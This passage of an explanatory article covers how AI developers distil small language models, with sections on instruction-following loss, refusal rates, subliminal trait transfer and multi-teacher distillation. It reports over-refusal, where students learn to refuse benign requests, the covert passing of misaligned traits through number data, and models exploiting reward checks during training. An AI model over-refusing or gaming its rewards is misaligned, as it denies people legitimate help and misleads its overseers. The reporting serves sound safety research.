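Training on documents alone cut the model's IFEval score by almost half. The engineers then mixed in chat data, made up of Qwen3-8B's own answers to a broad set of prompts. This prevented most of the loss, but no mixture kept the original score. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, the model learned less about the documents and still forgot some of its earlier behaviour.

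For the last row, the engineers used the released Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the 70/30 model as the student. The prompts were unrelated to the company's documents. On-policy distillation recovered four of the six lost points on IFEval, and the score on the documents rose too, perhaps because the model became better at using what it had learned.

More fine-tuning on the teacher's answers would probably not have worked as well as on-policy distillation. When the engineers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. They think this happened because any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's real probabilities. Each update pulls the model toward that batch's random deviations, and the fixed answers then fit the changed model slightly less well. On-policy distillation avoids this drift because the student keeps writing new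 text while the teacher's probabilities stay the same.

Thinking Machines attributes Qwen3-8B's instruction following to reinforcement learning and describes behaviour learned that way as fragile. But according to the Qwen3 Technical Report, Alibaba distilled the 8B, so the instruction following it lost had come from a teacher. This loss doesn't show that distilled behaviour is more fragile than behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, because Qwen3-32B did go through reinforcement learning and also lost instruction following, even when it trained on its own answers.

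This is good evidence that a teacher's token probabilities can transfer instruction following to a student. But the case was easy, because the teacher and student had the same size and nearly the same weights, and the student only had to recover a behaviour it used to have. A 0.6B model learning from a 32B teacher has to build the behaviour with far less capacity than its teacher. IFEval covers only instructions that a program can check, so the experiment doesn't show whether tone or refusals came back.

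### Refusals

Developers publish few safety results for individual small models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* includes alignment tests for instructions, preferred answers and writing, but none for harmful requests at any model size. For Gemma 3, Google had human raters check answers to many synthetic adversarial prompts. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes the rate of policy violations as low overall but gives no figure for each size. It does compare how much models of different sizes copy their training text, and finds that the 1B model copies less than the larger ones. The Allen Institute publishes a safety average for each size of OLMo 2, but those models went through their own preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so their scores don't show what distillation alone would do.

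Strauss and colleagues measured refusals directly in their experiment with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. They took prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and benign requests, and used a language model to classify whether each answer was a refusal. With each of three token-level objectives, the student came to refuse more harmful requests and fewer benign ones. The results held on separate test prompts and were averaged over three runs.

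The student in this experiment appears to be the released Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba had already distilled from a larger sibling. If so, Alibaba's distillation had left the 1.7B refusing more benign requests and fewer harmful ones than the 8B. Training on a few thousand relevant prompts then narrowed both gaps. This suggests that the 1.7B had the capacity to tell the requests apart better, and that Alibaba's prompts had trained it too little on this task.

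The over-refusal that came with the sequence-level objective has a precise explanation. Strauss and colleagues prove that this objective trains the student as if the teacher's probability for each next token v were

adjusted P_T(v) ∝ P_T(v) · e^(−D(v))

where D(v) is the reverse KL divergence between the student and the teacher over everything that follows v. D is small once a formulaic refusal has begun and large once a helpful answer has begun.

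Suppose the teacher starts refusing a benign request with probability 0.175, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate, and starts answering it with probability 0.825. Suppose also that D is 1 after the start of a refusal and 5 after the start of an answer (both values are invented). The adjusted weights are then 0.175 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.064 and 0.825 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.006, so the student's target probability of refusing is 92%.

As the student learns to write helpful answers the way the teacher does, D shrinks and the distortion fades, but a student that has stopped answering rarely gets to practise them. Strauss and colleagues saw the same over-refusal when they distilled Gemma 3 27B into Gemma 3 4B, so the problem is not limited to Qwen models or to students below 2B. Alibaba's students probably avoided this failure, because Alibaba describes its method as aligning the student's logits with the teacher's, which is consistent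 with a token-level objective.

Even successful distillation copies the teacher's mistakes. Qwen3-8B refused some of the benign requests, and a student that matched it perfectly would do the same. A developer could use preference tuning to reward the student for answering those requests. With distillation alone, the developer would have to correct the teacher first or choose another one.

These experiments also measured refusals on only one set of prompts. They don't show whether a small student would keep refusing as reliably as its teacher when someone repeatedly rewords a harmful request. A small model might be easier to mislead even if it refuses plain requests equally often.

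### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A developer can filter unsafe answers out of a teacher's text before training a student on it, as Google did for Gemma. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering may not be enough. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on these numbers also came to prefer owls, although the text contained no words.

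Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. When a misaligned teacher wrote the numbers, the student began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, according to Nature Asia. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model, for example when both were versions of GPT-4.1.

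Cloud and colleagues explain this by the teacher and student having the same initial weights. According to the summary of the theory in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

Suppose the teacher's weights are the starting weights plus a small change Δ, which is what made it fond of owls. Its outputs on any text then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. If a student with the same starting weights takes one training step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

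Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about, and the teacher's change includes its fondness for owls. If the student started from different weights, its J would belong to a different network, Δ would have no particular meaning for that network, and the argument would fail.

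In theory, a pruned student may therefore be more exposed than one trained separately, though this prediction does not come from an experiment. The two pruned Llama 3.2 models started with some of a teacher's weights, whereas Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B have different shapes and were apparently pretrained separately. But a pruned model inherits only part of its teacher's weights, and Meta's long retraining must have moved both students far from them. If Meta's teachers were base models, they would also have had few assistant traits to pass on.

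Later researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, which Cloud and colleagues used for their open models. LoRA writes each changed weight matrix as

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where W₀ is the original matrix, B and A are narrow matrices that training adjusts, r is their rank and α sets the size of the change. The rank limits how complicated the change can be. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak at low ranks, strongest in the middle and weak again at high ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins didn't transfer at all. With full fine-tuning, where training adjusts all the weights, the effect disappeared.

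How much of the preference transferred also depended on the wording around the question. Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. When Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt, most of the effect remained. The student had apparently tied the preference to a cue present throughout its training.

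If they are right, ordinary distillation should be fairly safe from this effect, provided the developer trains all the student's weights. They also saw no effect in Llama 3.1. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding in some open models but not in Mistral's Ministral, and finds that the effect's strength varies with the trait and the task.

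By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varies the starting weights, pretraining text, model size and architecture, and finds that subliminal learning does not require the teacher and student to share any of them. The models are base models rather than assistants, but some experiments use on-policy distillation, as does the second phase of Alibaba's recipe.

The two results may be compatible because the students receive different information. A student trained on lists of numbers sees no mention of animals, whereas one that writes about animals and sees the teacher's probabilities can learn directly that the teacher favours owls. Ordinary prose may also carry more information than numbers do. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding by Aden-Ali and colleagues that natural-language text can transmit a trait between different architectures, and that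 the use of numbers may explain why most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to transmit traits between different models failed.

Sibling distillation uses natural language and, in the on-policy phase, the teacher's probabilities, so a developer should not assume that different starting weights make a student safe. How much this matters for alignment is still uncertain, because most of the traits in these experiments are simple, such as a favourite animal or tree. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues name this as a limitation and say more work is needed on how complex traits might transfer.

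A student may also acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how a teacher with one trait changes the student's probability of showing each of several others, and warns that a test for the teacher's trait can miss these changes. A developer who checks the student only for the teacher's known flaw could therefore overlook a related one.

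### Can the teacher's safety tests stand in for the student's?

The Gemma 3 Technical Report states, as a rule of thumb, that thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. Google used this rule to justify streamlined testing for Gemma 3, with in-depth assessments of dangerous capabilities only where a model might pose a heightened risk.

The rule is reasonable for dangerous knowledge. A student recalls fewer facts and solves fewer hard problems than its larger sibling, so if the teacher can't help someone make a weapon, a student distilled from it almost certainly can't either, though specialised training could create exceptions.

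The rule is much less reliable for behaviour, because behaving well takes some ability. A model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it, and understand a benign request that sounds alarming before it can answer. A student can also depart far from its teacher. With the same teacher and prompts, Strauss and colleagues produced either a safer student or one that refused nearly everything, depending on the objective. Nor did size predict the safety losses in OLMo 2, which were much smaller at 7B than at 1B or 32B. A developer who had tested only the 7B would have missed most of the problem.

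A flaw in the teacher is a good reason to look for the same flaw in the student, but the student can also fail tests that the teacher passes. A student tends to copy its teacher's confidence on questions whose answers it never learned, so behaviour that is good in the teacher can become a fault in a smaller model. Relying on the teacher's refusal tests alone is hard to justify, because running a few thousand prompts through a 1B model takes very little compute compared with training it.

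## Why do developers distil instead of running the full pipeline at every size?

Alibaba says it distilled Qwen3's small models because doing so was cheaper and more convenient and produced better test scores. It doesn't claim that reinforcement learning fails on small models. Other developers have since used on-policy distillation to finish training some of the largest open models, so small size can't be the only reason to choose it.

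### Alibaba's reasons

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that distilling a small model takes less compute and development work than putting it through all four stages. It also reports better immediate scores, on a single attempt and over 64 attempts, and fine control over how the small models reason.

That control matters because Qwen3 users can turn reasoning off or limit its length. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. The large models' third training stage taught them to answer with or without reasoning, and the team found that they could then also answer from unfinished reasoning, without being trained to do so. Each small model would need that stage if trained separately, but the first phase of distillation covers both modes.

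The team says distillation gives a tenfold saving in GPU hours over "the four-stage training method". But its published comparison for the 8B model covers only reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, starting from a model that had already learned from a teacher. The saving over all four stages could be larger or smaller.

Reinforcement learning improved the 8B model in that comparison, so the team had no evidence that it fails at that size. The paper includes no such comparison for the 0.6B or 1.7B models. Alibaba may have seen reinforcement learning work poorly at those sizes, but that is only a guess.

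### Reasons that outsiders infer

Developers justify on-policy distillation by arguing that a teacher gives feedback on every token, but some also give reasons unrelated to the speed of learning, such as recovering skills that earlier training damaged. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) claims that every lab uses the first argument.

Alibaba may have chosen distillation because it was going to train its flagship anyway, so its small models could learn from a teacher it had already paid for. This explanation is simpler than the inference that small models fail too often to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. That can happen, but training on easier problems also fixes it, and Alibaba does not mention it.

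NVIDIA's choices fit that explanation. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA ran SFT, reinforcement learning in many environments and then RLHF on the Nano model itself. It published that report about six months before the one on the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, so Ultra probably wasn't finished in time to be Nano's teacher. NVIDIA does not give this as its reason for running the full pipeline on Nano.

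### What each size would need

Running the full pipeline on Qwen3's six small models would have taken 24 training stages, compared with 12 for the two phases of distillation. Alibaba could have reused its problems, answer-checking programs and reward models, but some of the work depends on the model being trained and would have had to be repeated for each one.

A problem that suits a 32B model may be far too hard for a 0.6B model, so each size needs its own selection of problems for reinforcement learning. The selection can also go out of date during training. When NVIDIA trained a model to use a command line, it remeasured the difficulty of the tasks each time accuracy stopped rising.

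The third stage also needs new data for each model. Alibaba had the large models write their own reasoning examples after reinforcement learning, so that further SFT would not damage what they had just learned. A small model would have to write its own examples too.

It is less clear how much tuning each size would need. The Qwen team kept the variety of the model's predictions steady or slowly rising during reinforcement learning, and reports that the run then improved without manual changes to its settings. The Chinese company Z.ai had more trouble with its flagship model, GLM-5. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how a fast but slightly unpredictable version of one operation ruined performance within a few steps. A smaller model with the same design could reuse the fix, so developers would not have to solve every problem again at each size.

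Developers also have to check that a model earns its rewards by doing the intended task. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a model to repair software in a copy of a real code repository. The model could have found the official repair in the repository's later history, so the engineers deleted that history and blocked commands that would download it again. NVIDIA also found that larger, more capable models were more likely to exploit weaknesses in a reward model, which is a reason to expect this part of RLHF to be easier with a small model.

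Finally, each stage can damage skills learned in an earlier one, so the developer must retest the model after each one. Distillation needs these tests too, but Qwen's on-policy phase has no reward model for the student to exploit and no answer checker to maintain. Distillation can also use fewer responses. Z.ai generated 32 responses to each problem in its reinforcement learning for reasoning, but only one per prompt in distillation, because the teacher's probabilities replace the comparison between responses in a group.

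### How several teachers train one student

Flagship developers mostly use on-policy distillation to combine skills. Xiaomi named the method multi-teacher on-policy distillation in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). It usually works like this:

1. The developer trains a general assistant with SFT.
2. It trains a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding or safety, normally by running reinforcement learning with that field's prompts and rewards.
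3. A student, which is often the general assistant itself, learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation. The specialist for each prompt's field grades the student's response.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the loss as a weighted sum over the specialists:

loss = Σ_i w_i · KL( π_S ‖ π_i )

Here π_S is the student, π_i is specialist i and w_i is its weight. If two specialists with equal weights graded the same prompt, the best student's probabilities would be proportional to the square root of the product of theirs. Suppose a coding specialist would answer a borderline request with probability 0.9 and refuse it with probability 0.1, while a safety specialist would do the reverse (the numbers are invented). The product is 0.09 for both answering and refusing, so the student would refuse half the time, unlike either specialist. Choosing the relevant specialist for each prompt avoids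 this compromise, but developers still have to decide which specialist handles borderline requests.

By default, Xiaomi adds an ordinary reward to the teacher's signal:

signal = log( P_T(token) / P_S(token) ) + α · A

A is the advantage from reinforcement learning, which is the same for every token in a response, and α is its weight. In the 17 × 6 example, the teacher gave the wrong total of 108 a signal of +0.06 because it followed from the student's earlier mistake. If A is −1 for the wrong answer and α is 0.5, the signal becomes −0.44, so training discourages the wrong total. But it also discourages the correct "60", whose signal falls from +0.10 to −0.40, so the added reward brings back some of reinforcement learning's imprecision.

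### Flagship models in 2025 and 2026

Alibaba described distillation for its small models in 2025. By early 2026, Xiaomi and Z.ai were reporting on-policy distillation in flagship models, and DeepSeek and NVIDIA followed within months.

| Model | Teachers | Role of distillation | Reinforcement learning that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (309B) | Specialists in areas such as search, coding, mathematics and safety; the student itself for some skills | Final stage, instead of merging the specialists' weights | On the specialists, with a reward also added during distillation |
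| GLM-5 | Its own checkpoints from earlier stages | Added as the final stage | Reasoning, agentic and general reinforcement learning on the model itself |
| DeepSeek-V4 (284B and 1.6T) | More than ten specialists | Replaced reinforcement learning on all fields together | On every specialist |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialists; the student itself for other areas | Added in two rounds after RLVR | RLVR on the student, then reinforcement learning on most specialists, including RLHF for chat |

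DeepSeek's approach is the closest to the one Alibaba chose for its small models. DeepSeek writes that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" a reinforcement learning stage, but it had already trained every specialist model with SFT and then GRPO. For tasks that a program can't check, each model in training also graded its own answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train this grading too.

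These developers all describe problems with combining skills. Xiaomi describes a see-saw effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. Z.ai found that successive reinforcement learning stages gradually eroded skills learned earlier. NVIDIA had so many training environments that each contributed only a few examples to a batch, which weakened the signal for each field. DeepSeek says distillation avoids the losses that often come from merging weights or from running reinforcement learning on all fields together.

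Mixing fields in training does not always cause conflicts. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on mathematics, science, code and tool-assisted reasoning together and saw steady gains in all four. These skills are closely related, so conflicts may arise mainly between less related skills, such as solving problems and writing in a natural style.

NVIDIA's scores show how much reinforcement learning on the student itself contributed before distillation.

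| Nemotron 3 Ultra | After SFT | After RLVR | After distillation | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

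RLVR produced most of the improvement in instruction following, while distillation made the student better than its specialist at command-line tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, distillation closed only 17% of the gap. NVIDIA's explanation is that the reasoning specialist had trained on many DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen, so the student rarely wrote anything similar for the specialist to reinforce.

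Xiaomi claims that its method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every field. Its own results mostly support this, since the student matched, beat or came within a point of its best teacher on ten of twelve tests. But the student scored 6.3 points lower than its best teacher on web search, and 86.2 against 90.1 on creative writing, so distillation did not remove the see-saw effect completely. Xiaomi also trained a safety specialist, but none of the twelve tests measures safety.

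The developers also disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. DeepSeek compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because estimates based only on the student's chosen token were noisy and often made training unstable. NVIDIA found that using more of the teacher's probabilities didn't improve results overall and made them worse on some agent tasks. It suspects these probabilities are less reliable when the student's text is unfamiliar to the teacher.

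The method has continued to spread. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes its use in MiMo-V2.5, which handles images as well as text. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), a 250B model learned from twelve specialist models with no added reward. NVIDIA used the method again for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) notes that some scores peaked within a few steps and then fell.

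### Merging is not compression

These flagships may be irrelevant to whether reinforcement learning fails on small models. Hugging Face observes that their teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. Each is a better teacher because it has specialised, not because it is larger. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise discusses MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 as examples of combining experts, where the difficulty is choosing the right teacher and resolving conflicts. Alibaba, by contrast, had to fit the behaviour of a large model into a much smaller one.

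The reply is correct that the flagships do not show why Alibaba left reinforcement learning out of its small models, or what would have happened if it had kept it. But they do show that a developer can replace a reinforcement stage with distillation even when reinforcement learning works well at that size, as it did when the developer trained the teachers. So the decision to distil is weak evidence that reinforcement learning failed. Merging can also work on small models, as Liu, Li and colleagues showed by combining two 4B specialists.

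The difference between merging and compression matters when a model is trained to be honest about what it knows. NVIDIA started its factuality specialist from the student after RLVR and rewarded it for declining to answer when uncertain. The two models therefore knew much the same facts, so the student could copy the specialist's judgement about when to decline. A small model can't safely copy that judgement from a much larger teacher, because the teacher knows facts that the small model doesn't.

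### Who can copy the recipe?

Distillation passes on the results of reinforcement learning, so some model has to go through that training first. Li, Zuo and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3 as in DeepSeek's distilled models. A 1.7B student gained little from Qwen3-4B but much more from a copy of that teacher that had undergone further reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Another company can do the reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's reasoning specialist learned from solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had learned from DeepSeek's reinforcement-trained specialists. NVIDIA fine-tuned on the text of those solutions, so it didn't need access to the teacher's probabilities. Alibaba's second phase requires those probabilities, so a developer that can only buy a teacher's answers can't reproduce it.

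An open model's probabilities are available to anyone who downloads it, but the model may still be a poor teacher for a student from a different pipeline. *MOPD* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with specialist teachers that shared its origin, then replaced the mathematics specialist with the stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B. Training became progressively less stable, and one version collapsed at around step 18. Alibaba names the same 235B model as one of two possible teachers for its own 30B-A3B, but Alibaba had first trained that student on teachers' responses.

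NVIDIA had a similar problem with specialists whose SFT differed from the student's. A brief round of SFT on data like the specialist's raised the student's final BrowseComp score from 33.0 to 44.4. An outside developer could do the same with text from an open teacher if the two models divide text into the same tokens.

Using large teachers also takes considerable engineering. DeepSeek keeps its teachers' weights in shared storage and loads them when needed. For every token, it saves the output of the teacher's last internal layer (7,168 numbers for the larger V4 model) instead of about 128,000 logits, and recalculates the logits during training.

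A developer without a suitable teacher, or without access to the teacher's probabilities, can still run reinforcement learning on its small model. It can first fine-tune the model on another company's published solutions, or start from a model another company has already distilled, as DeepScaleR's developers did.
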